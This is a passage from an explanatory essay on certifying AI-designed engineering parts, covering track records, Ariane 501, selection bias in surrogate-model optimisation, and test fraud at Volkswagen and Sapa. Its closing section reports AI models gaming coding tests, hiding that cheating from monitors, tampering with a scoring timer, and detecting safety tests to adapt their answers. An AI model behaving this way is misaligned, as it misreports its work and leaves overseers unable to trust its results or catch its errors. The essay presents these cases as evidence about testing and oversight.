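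Failures that nobody notices also raise the bound. If the load test detects only half of the bad designs, a thousand passes give a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it detects one in twenty, the bound is 6%. A crack that takes 20,000 flights to grow will not appear in a load test or in the first year of service, so the thousand passes provide no evidence about that kind of failure.

Poor records cause a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can make a car brake. A log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake when it should have. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Errors can also be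 hard to identify, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake.

Finally, the AI model that designs the components has to stay the same throughout the track record, but suppliers replace models often. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving is needed when a company updates its self-driving car after the 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs none. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

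The last figure is more than the old version originally needed because the assessor had checks that justified 90% confidence in the old version's design, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the company repeats those checks on the new version and they justify the same confidence, it can start again and needs only 69 million miles. For a retrained AI designer, repeating the checks may therefore be more useful than arguing that the new model is an improvement.

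A company might retrain a model because it found a flaw. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 because its engineers relied on software with a good record on another rocket. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains the cause in detail.

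The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, which measure its motion and orientation. One was active and the other was a backup. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

Part of this software aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

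The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the horizontal variable was either physically limited or had a large margin.

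This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number became too large. The backup unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut itself down. The active unit did the same a fraction of a second later, because it was running the same software on the same flight. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply into the airflow that its boosters tore away, which triggered its self-destruct system.

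Nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier had no reason to test for it. Engineers had also planned to include the real units' electronics and software in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted their reasons as technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

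The board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure. The supplier could have put a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory. After the accident, engineers reproduced the whole chain of events on a computer. A case study, *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, puts the loss at about $370 million and the delay at a year. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that engineers would switch off the alignment function after lift-off and test the electronics on real trajectories.

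Another thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because the number could not reach the limit on that rocket. The backup added no protection because both units had the same flaw. An AI designer that reuses proven code or a proven joint could make the same mistake in many products before anyone flew the first.

### What regulators accept as a record

The clearest rules for using a track record are in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. A company can use a device that was not developed to the standard if it can show that the device is "proven in use".

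The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding. The user needs recorded hours of operation, a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, and regular data reviews. The user must also show that the old application is clearly comparable with the new one, and keep records of every revision of the device's built-in software. According to Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software*, the earlier conditions of use must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones, and any difference requires further analysis and testing. Under that rule, Ariane 5's new trajectory would have required both.

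The standard has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest. At level 2, a system that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, three million hours without a dangerous failure would show this with 95% confidence, and a hundred devices running continuously could reach that total in about three and a half years. At level 4, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so the same hundred devices would need more than 340 years. The specification for existing software, IEC (2016), covers proven-in-use claims only at levels 1 and 2.

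The rules are still changing. According to IEC, voting closed in November 2026 on a new edition of part 7 of the standard, which revises the explanation of "proven in use".

All of this concerns the track record of a device. If an AI system designs a valve controller and a hundred copies run for years without a dangerous failure, that controller could qualify like any other, but the next controller the AI system designs would start with no record.

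Vaccine regulation comes closer to a precedent for giving credit to a method. Flu vaccine makers change the virus strains in their products most years, and the FDA does not ask for a new effectiveness trial each time. In August 2022 it also authorised Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech covid boosters updated for the BA.4 and BA.5 variants before human trials of those exact versions had produced results. It relied on the record of the original vaccines, human trials of boosters updated for an earlier variant, and animal data.

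Each company kept the same manufacturing process, the same fatty particles to carry the RNA and the same total amount of RNA. Only part of the RNA sequence changed, and it still encoded a version of the same viral protein. The companies still tested each batch for quality, and the authorities continued to monitor people after vaccination.

Products built on the same technology can also have the same dangers. In June 2025 the FDA gave Sarepta, a gene therapy company, a "platform" designation for the virus that carries its treatments into cells. The designation would have let the company reuse data from one product in applications for others. The FDA revoked it the following month, after three patients who had received treatments based on that virus died of liver failure.

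An updated vaccine differs from the previous version by a small, known change. When an AI system designs parts, the system usually stays the same but the whole part may change. The vaccine precedent would fit an AI system that varies one feature of a tested part within fixed limits, but it gives little support to one that draws a new shape every time.

### Continuing to test a random sample

A manufacturer that stops testing because of a good record also stops adding to that record. If the next hundred designs go into service untested, nobody learns whether they would have passed. Service experience will eventually replace some of the missing evidence, but passengers or patients bear the risk in the meantime.

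The manufacturer can test a random sample instead of every design. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 bracket designs a year, and the manufacturer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. If 299 randomly chosen designs all pass, the manufacturer can skip the remaining tests, about 97% of the total. The calculation is the same as for an A-basis allowable.

Testing only a sample saves less work when the system produces fewer designs. If it produces only 300 a year, the manufacturer has to test 189 of them to rule out three or more bad ones. To be 95% confident that none of 10,000 designs is bad, it would have to test 9,500 of them.

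Someone other than the designer should draw the sample after the designs are final. If engineers choose the designs that look doubtful, or the AI system can predict which ones they will test, the results don't represent the untested designs. The manufacturer should also test some of the AI system's highest-ranked designs, because a search for the best design favours errors that a random sample may miss.

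Sampling limits the damage from a bad change but does not prevent it. Suppose the manufacturer tests 25 designs a month, and 2% of the designs from a new version of the AI system are bad. The laboratory will find the first bad one after an average of 50 tests, which take about two months. By then the system will have produced almost 1,700 designs, including about 33 bad ones, and nearly all of them could already be in service. The manufacturer then has to stop waiving tests, find the cause and trace every released design that might share it.

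It would be safer to test all of the first 299 designs from each new version before releasing any untested. A version with 2% bad designs would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing. This would delay releases while the laboratory caught up, so the manufacturer would have a good reason not to change versions every month.

Rushby and colleagues describe a gradual release to deal with failures that appear only in service. The regulator first needs enough confidence in a small fleet over perhaps six months. If that period passes without a failure, the experience supports a larger fleet for the next six months. This approach suits an AI-designed part that the manufacturer makes in quantity and leaves unchanged. It does not work if every aircraft carries a different design, unless the designs are similar enough that experience with one is evidence about another.

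## How a search for the best design finds the model's errors

A random sample of an AI system's designs shows how good its typical design is, but a manufacturer usually builds the design the system ranks first. A design can rank first either because it is very good or because the system's model greatly overestimates how good it is.

The model is often a learned surrogate. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) call surrogates the standard way to reduce the computation needed to simulate complex systems, but say they add uncertainty. A surrogate can score millions of shapes in the time a laboratory takes to test one, so the AI system has millions of chances to find a shape that the surrogate scores too high.

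### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten brackets would all break at exactly 100 kilonewtons. A model predicts the strength of each with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 kilonewtons. For a bracket chosen at random, the prediction is right on average. But the manufacturer chooses the bracket with the highest prediction, and the model has probably overestimated that bracket's strength.

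Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). According to their figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the highest of ten such predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. The winning bracket's predicted strength therefore averages 107.7 kilonewtons, although the bracket actually breaks at 100 kilonewtons.

Let A be the bracket the manufacturer chose and B the one that is truly strongest. The predicted strength of A is at least as high as that of B, or the manufacturer would have chosen B. The true strength of A is no higher than that of B. The model must therefore overrate A by at least as much as it overrates B. Its error on B averages zero, so its error on A averages zero or more.

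The curse is weaker when the candidates differ more in true strength. With three equally strong brackets, the winner's prediction is 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. This falls to 0.54 if their true strengths are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. Late in an optimiser's search, most of the remaining candidates are slight variations on one good shape, so the curse tends to be strong. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures above after a mistake in their simulation had made the curse look too weak, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

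Errors that all the candidates share do not add to the curse. If the model assumes that the metal is 5% stronger than it is, all the predictions rise together and the ranking hardly changes. The predictions are still wrong, but testing any one bracket would reveal the error.

### Near-perfect accuracy and the worst possible choice

Ma and Zhao, two researchers at Ohio State University, have worked out what the curse means for someone who wants to skip an experiment. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, begin with the usual measure of a model's accuracy, R². It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average every time:

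R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose that out of a thousand brackets, half hold the load and score 1, and half fail and score 0. The average score is 0.5, so the squared differences from the average add up to 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. If a model predicts 999 of the scores exactly but gives one failed bracket a score of 1.1, its squared errors add up to 1.21, and its R² is 1 − 1.21/250, or 0.995. Most engineers would be very happy with that R². But a search for the highest predicted score would choose the bracket with 1.1, which fails.

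A model with a very poor R² can also choose the best design. If two brackets have true scores of 0 and 1 and a model predicts 0 and 10, R² is −161, but the model still chooses the better bracket. A model's choices depend on the order of its predictions. Ma and Zhao prove that a model's choice is always within a given tolerance of the best available design if, and only if, the model never ranks a design above one that is better by more than that tolerance. NASA's simulation of the EXCITE brackets failed this test for strength because it rated the printed design above the milled one, which was stronger.

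### How large the selection tax can be

Ma and Zhao call the amount by which a model overrates its first choice the "selection tax". Suppose the model's errors average zero, have a typical size σ, and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve. The average tax on the best of N candidates is then at most

2σ√(ln N)

For a million candidates, ln N is 13.8 and its square root is 3.72, so the limit is about 7.4σ. They also construct a case in which the tax is provably large. All the candidates are equally good, the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the average tax is at least

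(1 − 1/e) × σ × z

where z is the number of standard deviations that only one value in N exceeds. For a million candidates z is 4.75, which gives about 3.0σ. The actual average in this case is about 4.9σ.

Suppose σ is 5% of the ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the largest load engineers expect in service. An optimiser removes metal until the predicted strength equals the ultimate load, so the predicted margin of safety is zero.

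| Selection tax | Share of ultimate load | True strength, as a multiple of the largest expected load |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0σ (the provable minimum in the constructed case) | 15% | 1.3 |
| 4.9σ (the actual average in that case) | 24% | 1.1 |
| 7.4σ (the upper limit) | 37% | 0.9 |

In the first two rows, the safety factor keeps the part from breaking in normal service, but the tax uses up almost half of the reserve in the first row and nearly three quarters in the second, leaving less to cover a bad batch of metal or an unusual gust. In the last row, the part could break under a load that engineers expect it to meet. The part in the middle case would need a predicted margin of about 0.24 to have a true margin of zero.

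The expected overestimate of the chosen design's performance grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from ten equally good candidates to a million raises it from 1.5σ to 4.9σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's error. Halving σ halves the overestimate, so a manufacturer gains more from a better model than from a shorter search. But engineers usually measure σ on ordinary designs, and an optimiser often ends up with unusual ones, where the model's errors may be much larger and may not average zero.

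The FAA's guidance on simulated seat crashes sets a ceiling of 1,430 pounds on the predicted spine load, based on a legal limit of 1,500 pounds and a standard deviation of 42. This allowance for error is sensible for a single prediction but can be too small when an optimiser picks the best of many. If an optimiser simulates a thousand seats that all have a true load of 1,566 pounds, and the simulation's errors are independent with the same standard deviation, the lowest prediction will on average be 3.24 standard deviations, or 136 pounds, too low. The best-looking seat would then meet the ceiling, with a predicted load of 1,430 pounds, even though its true load is above the legal limit. The real effect would be smaller because variants of one seat resemble each other, so their errors would be correlated.

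### Predictions may propose but not certify

Ma and Zhao propose a rule for using an imperfect model safely. Software may use predictions freely to decide what to try next, and may even train new models on them. But real measurements must support every certified conclusion, including which design passes, when the search may stop and what strength to report. They prove that these conclusions are then correct with the stated confidence, however bad the model is, although a bad model leads to wasted measurements.

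A hypothetical example shows why predictions should not be counted as test results. A model rates a useless design above a good one. A program records each of the model's predictions as if it were a laboratory result, then runs the model again. Each prediction matches the last exactly, so the calculated margin of error shrinks towards zero. The program soon certifies the useless design with great confidence, without testing anything. Something similar can happen by accident when a company retrains a surrogate on its own predictions and then counts them as data.

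The proof does not rule out using a model's predictions as evidence when engineers have calibrated them against real measurements. QuesTek's forecast of a steel's minimum strength seems to meet this condition, because the company fitted its simulated spread of strengths to thirty real samples.

### An audit of the model's choices

A manufacturer could check a model by testing randomly chosen designs and counting how many it badly overrates. Suppose that share is p. If the model then picks from N candidates, the chance that at least one of them is badly overrated is

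1 − (1 − p)^N

In the worst case, the search picks such a candidate whenever there is one. With p at 1% and 100 candidates, that happens 63% of the time. To keep the chance of a bad choice below 1%, p would have to be below about one in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 random tests with no failures, by the 3/n rule.

Ma and Zhao's audit needs far fewer tests because it copies what the manufacturer will actually do:

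1. Engineers generate a fresh set of candidates in the same way, and in the same number, as in real use.
2. The model picks its favourite.
3. The laboratory measures only that design, and the engineers record whether the model overrated it by more than an agreed tolerance.
4. They repeat this about 300 times. If no choice is bad, they can be 95% confident that the model chooses badly less than 1% of the time.

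The 300 again comes from the 3/n rule, applied here to the model's choices. A model that passes gets what Ma and Zhao call a license, which covers one fitted model and one way of generating candidates. The license lapses when the company retrains the model or conditions change.

This license means that the chosen design is about as good as the model predicts, not that it is the best available. Showing that a search using the model rarely misses a much better design takes far more measurements. With 100 candidates and a failure target of 10%, it takes about 6,000, and Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit could do it with far fewer. The license is enough for safety, because the existence of a slightly better design doesn't make the chosen one dangerous.

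Three hundred load tests are affordable for small brackets but not for rocket engines. A 1% failure rate is also too high for many critical parts. The audit solves the problem of testing the wrong designs, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to rule out.

### What the experiments found

Ma and Zhao tried their methods on three design tasks from machine learning, not on physical parts. In two tasks, the designs were combinations of settings for learning programs, 1,152 in one and 576 in the other. In the third, they were 15,625 small image-recognition networks. A measurement meant training the program or network and scoring it. Every candidate's score was already recorded, so Ma and Zhao could compare each choice with the right answer. The proofs apply to any kind of design, but the measured failure rates and savings may not carry over to metal parts.

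Average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model will badly overrate the design it selects. Ma and Zhao fitted two simple linear models to the same task using the same recipe. On randomly chosen candidates, one model badly overrated 24.7% and the other 25.2%. But when each model was used to select the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, the first never selected a badly overrated one and the second always did. Only the second model made serious errors at the top of its ranking, which is where a search selects its designs.

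Across 432 fitted models, R² predicted the quality of a model's choices fairly well on the two simpler tasks but poorly on the image networks, where the rank correlation fell to 0.33. The results of an audit of 120 rounds had a correlation of at least 0.80 with that quality on every task.

Audited screening also required fewer measurements. Random testing takes about 100 measurements to find each design in the top 1%. Ma and Zhao needed about four when they used an audited model to pick the best of 100 candidates, a 25-fold reduction. Counting the measurements used for the audit and the training data, the reduction was 14-fold for a project that needed 100 designs and sixfold for one that needed 25. They acknowledge that random testing is a weak baseline, and that a more efficient search without a surrogate could close part of the gap.

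The saving came entirely from not measuring the candidates that the model ranked lower. Ma and Zhao still measured every chosen design, and about three out of four were outside the top 1%. The experiment therefore supports using a model to decide which parts to test, but not putting its top-ranked design into service untested.

They also tested how soon a license stops being reliable as the mix of candidates changes. Twelve models had licenses guaranteeing that a choice would fall below a set value at most 20% of the time. As weak candidates gradually became more common, the worst model first exceeded this limit after about a fifth of the mix had changed. A new audit of 120 measurements restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. The old licenses lasted quite well, but engineers normally cannot tell how far the mix has shifted, so Ma and Zhao advise renewing the license after any change.

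### Searches that exploited simulator errors

Ordinary prediction errors are scattered, and a search tends to pick designs whose errors happen to be favourable. An error in the simulator can be worse because a search can keep changing the design in ways that make the error larger. Researchers first saw this regularly in evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a set of designs, keep the ones that score best and repeat the process.

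*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from the field's history, several of them about searches that exploited simulator errors. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the program controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good program stops the aircraft quickly without straining the pilot or the equipment. Feldt expected slow progress, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain. A similar overflow caused the loss of Ariane 5, but the rocket reached the faulty value by accident, whereas Feldt's algorithm kept the faulty programs because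 they scored so well.

Other simulators failed in ways that are closer to structural design. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that calculated motion in short time steps, and used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so their feet could sink into the ground between time steps. The simulator then pushed the feet out with a force that had no physical source, which moved the robots along. An algorithm that looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point. When physicists corrected the model, the algorithm found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as the best known designs and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

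Topology optimisers, which produced NASA's bone-like brackets, have a well-known version of the same problem. A stress model built from simple elements can greatly overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard of solid and empty cells, so an unrestrained optimiser fills parts of the design with checkerboards. Commercial software prevents this with filters or better elements. Engineers could write those filters only because the pattern is easy to see and they understood its cause.

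Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such exploits happen. Most of the exploits were absurd enough for a person to notice, but a part that is 10% too weak because of a subtle modelling error would look like any other part. The researchers usually fixed the faults they found. A company could likewise use an optimiser to search for errors in its simulator before relying on the simulator for real designs.

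### Molecules and materials that failed in the laboratory

Most of the good physical evidence comes from drug discovery, where laboratories routinely make and test a model's favourites.

In *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese drug company Chugai tried to make an antibody bind more strongly to its target. They trained a model on antibodies they had already measured and ran two searches. The first looked for the highest predicted binding, and the second subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from that prediction. The laboratory then tried to produce the top 48 antibodies from each search. Cells made so little of the antibodies from the first search that the team could not measure whether they bound. Almost all of those from the second were produced, and five bound better than any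 antibody in the training data.

The failures were only partly errors in prediction. The model predicted binding, but not whether cells could produce the antibody. This mattered less for the antibodies in the training data, because the team had managed to measure them. The search then moved to unfamiliar sequences, which cells could not safely be assumed to produce. Similarly, a structural optimiser could find a bracket that its model predicts will be strong but that a factory cannot make without cracks.

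In drug discovery, a docking program searches a library of molecules by fitting each one into a pocket on a protein and scoring how well it should bind. The blog Practical Fragments (2024) explains that the scoring method wrongly ranks some molecules near the top, although they do nothing in the laboratory. These molecules are rare, but they can make up a growing share of the top-ranked ones as libraries reach billions of entries.

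*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) reports that laboratories tested 1,293 high-ranking molecules against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, and 247 of them worked. That 19% success rate is excellent in drug discovery, where the laboratory tests every candidate anyway, but it is far too low for the ranking to replace the test, since about four in five of the high-ranking molecules failed.

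A larger search can still be worthwhile. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a search of 1.7 billion molecules with an earlier one of 99 million. The larger search had twice the success rate and found more potent molecules. The earlier rate is uncertain because only 44 molecules were tested, but the result makes sense. A larger library contains both more molecules that work and more that only appear to, and whether the search improves depends on the balance between them.

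There is less evidence of this kind from materials. MatterGen's crystal was less stiff than its target, which fits the pattern, but this is only one case. Ma and Zhao also point to the disputed A-Lab compounds.

### More cautious predictions

One remedy is to make the model conservative, so that it tends to underrate designs. This can work well: Goddard's conservative analysis of its brackets underestimated their strength by far more than any selection tax in the table above. The drawback is that designs come out heavier, when the optimiser is meant to reduce weight.

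Learned models are harder to make reliably pessimistic. Ma and Zhao trained two models the same way, aiming for each prediction to fall below the true value about 80% of the time. The models performed similarly on random candidates, overrating 9.0% and 11.6% of them by more than the tolerance. But when each model was used to choose from sets of 100 candidates, the second model's choice fell short of its predicted value by more than the tolerance 30% of the time, while the first model's choices did not. Similarly, error bands that were supposed to fail 20% of the time did so on random candidates, but failed on up to 99% of the model's choices.

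Smith and Winkler recommend a statistical correction that pulls each prediction towards the average of similar designs:

corrected value = m + (prediction − m) × s² / (s² + σ²)

Here m is the average true strength of the family, s is the standard deviation of the true strengths, and σ is the typical error of the model. If a family of brackets averages 100 kilonewtons and both s and σ are 5, a prediction of 110 is corrected to 105. The correction removes the curse on average if the figures for m, s and σ are right, but Ben-Haim questions where they would come from. A company could use past load tests for ordinary brackets, but it has no family to average for a shape unlike any it has tested.

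An uncertainty penalty like the one at Chugai keeps the search close to familiar designs. It depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, but a model can assign low uncertainty to a wrong prediction. The penalty also does not distinguish promising unfamiliar designs from impossible ones. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) points out that many unfamiliar protein sequences are biologically invalid as well as uncertain, and adds a model trained on large collections of biological sequences to steer the search away from invalid ones. No comparable collection exists for bone-like brackets.

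Among Ma and Zhao's linear models, distance from the training data identified nearly all the ones that chose badly. It was no better than guessing for models built from decision trees, although that comparison included only seven bad models.

### A second simulator

A second simulator can be a very effective check if its errors are independent of the first's. The engineers should keep it out of the search, so that the winning design isn't selected for the second simulator's errors and its prediction for that design is right on average. If the optimiser instead uses the average of the two predictions, the typical error falls only from σ to σ/√2. This reduces the expected overestimate of the winner's performance by 29%, whereas a separate check afterwards would expose all of it on average.

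*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes such a check, in which researchers used a different scoring method to re-examine top-ranked molecules from docking. None of the 39 molecules flagged as probable artifacts worked in the laboratory, compared with 57% of the 89 judged plausible. The other 43% failed even though they had passed both methods.

A newer or more sophisticated model is not necessarily better as a second check. The AmpC comparison also tested two recent AI models, Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, on the 1,293 molecules. The docking score ranked a molecule that works above one that doesn't about 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Boltz-2 and 61% for AlphaFold 3.

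Simulators can also share errors. Two stress programs from different companies may both assume that the metal has no pores and that the drawing shows every load. Both would then predict that a bracket will hold when a pore will make it crack, and the matching results would make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer.

### Tests aimed at the chosen design

Measuring the selected design in the laboratory directly addresses the error introduced by choosing the design with the best prediction, because the result does not depend on the model that chose it. It is also the most efficient way to repair a faulty model. In a simulation, Ma and Zhao deliberately corrupted a model's predictions and then corrected them one at a time. The model passed its audit again after between 50 and 530 corrections when they started with the highest-ranked designs, but 6,400 corrections were not enough when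 they chose designs at random.

The test should load the features that gave the design its high rank. If the optimiser saved weight by replacing a solid flange with thin branches, engineers should test the junctions between the branches and check whether the thinnest one buckles. Comparing the top design with a more conventional runner-up also helps, because it shows which features account for the predicted improvement, and the model is most likely to be wrong about those features.

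Load tests miss cracks that grow slowly, and an optimiser can make those cracks more likely. If its model left out fatigue, the optimiser may have removed the metal that would have prevented a crack, and the chosen design could still pass the load test easily.

Repeated testing can reintroduce the curse. Suppose a weak design has a 5% chance of passing because its test specimen happens to be unusually strong, and a manufacturer tests designs in ranked order until one passes. If the first twenty designs are all weak, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The manufacturer should therefore record every failure and retest the design that finally passes, using new specimens from a different batch.

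## Designs made to pass the checks

An optimiser has no intent when it exploits an error in a simulator, and engineers can correct the error once they notice it. Checking becomes harder when the designer is rewarded for passing the checks, and harder still when the designer knows about a flaw and hides it.

### Honest errors, test-shaped designs and concealed flaws

If a bracket passes its load test but cracks after two years of vibration, the designer may have forgotten about vibration. An honest error like this is unrelated to the choice of tests, so another kind of test has a fair chance of exposing it.

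An AI-designed component that passes its tests may be fitted to those tests rather than sound in general. If an AI system trains on thousands of brackets and earns a reward whenever one passes the load test, it learns to put metal where it helps pass that test. It earns nothing for making the bracket resist vibration. Even if the system has no notion that the bracket is flawed, the remaining weaknesses will tend to be ones the tests don't detect, because training has removed the ones they do.

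Or the bracket may have a concealed flaw that its maker knows about. The maker could be a person, a company or conceivably an AI system, and has some reason to let the flaw through, such as saving money or meeting a deadline.

The usual statistics fail when a flaw is deliberately hidden. Suppose the bracket will meet 1,000 combinations of load, temperature and vibration in service, and fails in 50 of them. A laboratory tests 60 combinations. If the failures are unrelated to the choice of tests, the chance that all 60 tests miss them is only about 4%. But a maker who knows which combinations will be tested can confine the failures to the other 940, and then the tests will miss them all. Ten times as many tests would not help if the maker knew those too. A good bracket and one designed to hide its flaws would both pass every test, so passing doesn't help the laboratory tell which it has.

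### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016.

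Regulators still required physical tests. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, describes two further rounds of testing after production, one by manufacturers and one by the EPA, which tests a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither round detected a problem.

Researchers at West Virginia University used a portable instrument to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary Californian roads, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. California's regulator also tested those two cars on the standard laboratory cycle, where they emitted 0.022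 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, both within the limit.

The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road but emitted about ten times as much as allowed on hilly rural routes. Nobody had accused BMW of cheating when Yacobucci wrote, so a bad road result does not prove deception. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem that it said a recall would fix, and the EPA had to establish what the software did.

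The check that would have caught Volkswagen was available before the cars went on sale. The same university centre had developed its first mobile equipment for measuring diesel emissions a decade earlier, in the late 1990s. Regulators also had reason to be suspicious. Yacobucci recounts that in 1973 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a "defeat device", and in 1998 it made similar accusations against seven makers of heavy engines.

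### Falsified certificates for aluminium

Volkswagen's cars did pass the official test, whereas Sapa Profiles, an aluminium supplier in Oregon, altered the results of tests its metal had failed.

In 2009 NASA lost the Orbiting Carbon Observatory when the fairing of its Taurus XL rocket, the shell that protects the satellite during the climb, failed to separate. Investigators could not find the technical cause, and in 2011 NASA lost the Glory satellite in the same way. NASA later traced both failures to faulty aluminium in a joint that a small explosive charge was supposed to break. The two losses cost more than $700 million.

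The Department of Justice says the supplier and its parent company admitted altering the results of tensile tests, in which a machine stretches a sample until it tears. This went on for nearly 20 years. According to the department's summary of the charges, the purpose was to hide inconsistent quality and avoid delays that would have cut profits. The companies agreed to pay $46 million, but the supplier disputes NASA's account, and the settlement did not determine liability for the launch failures.

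A buyer could have caught this fraud cheaply by breaking some of the delivered metal. If one extrusion in ten was too weak, a random sample of 29 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one weak piece. NASA could not retest every component, as its director of launch services said, but testing a sample would have made falsification risky.

The two frauds needed different checks:

| Check | Volkswagen's emissions | Sapa's aluminium |
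|---|---|---|
| The maker runs the official test | The cars passed | Staff altered failing results |
| An outsider repeats the official test | The cars passed again | Would probably have found weak metal |
| An outsider measures the product in normal use | Found the excess emissions | Would have shown nothing until the joint had to break |

The supplier's owner, Hydro, says the business spent over $11 million on equipment that automates tensile testing, so nobody can alter a result by hand. This removes one opportunity for fraud, but results from a buyer's own samples are better evidence because the supplier never handles those results. Such frauds continue. NASA's Office of Inspector General reports more than $36 million in criminal restitution over a decade from cases of defective or misrepresented products, and describes a recent scheme involving fraudulent pressure-test certificates.

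### What AI systems have done

Training on coding tasks can produce the software equivalent of a bracket shaped to pass its test. The AI system writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes automatic tests. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training had learned to make the tests pass without writing the program they were meant to check. It often stated this plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model kept cheating but largely stopped writing about it. This result is worrying because the penalty made the cheating harder to detect.

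METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In some attempts, it tampered with the timer that measured its program's speed. The model answered no when asked whether this was what the user wanted, so it could distinguish a good score from a good program, at least when prompted.

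Newer models can also often detect that they are being tested, for example from unrealistic data in the test environment. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. Volkswagen's software also changed its behavior when it detected a test, but Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed it to do so.

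Reading an AI designer's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way for a company to catch it being dishonest. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) assessed how oversight of AI was likely to change, drawing partly on 25 expert interviews. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Both teams work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases the same conclusion on AISI's testing of models before release.

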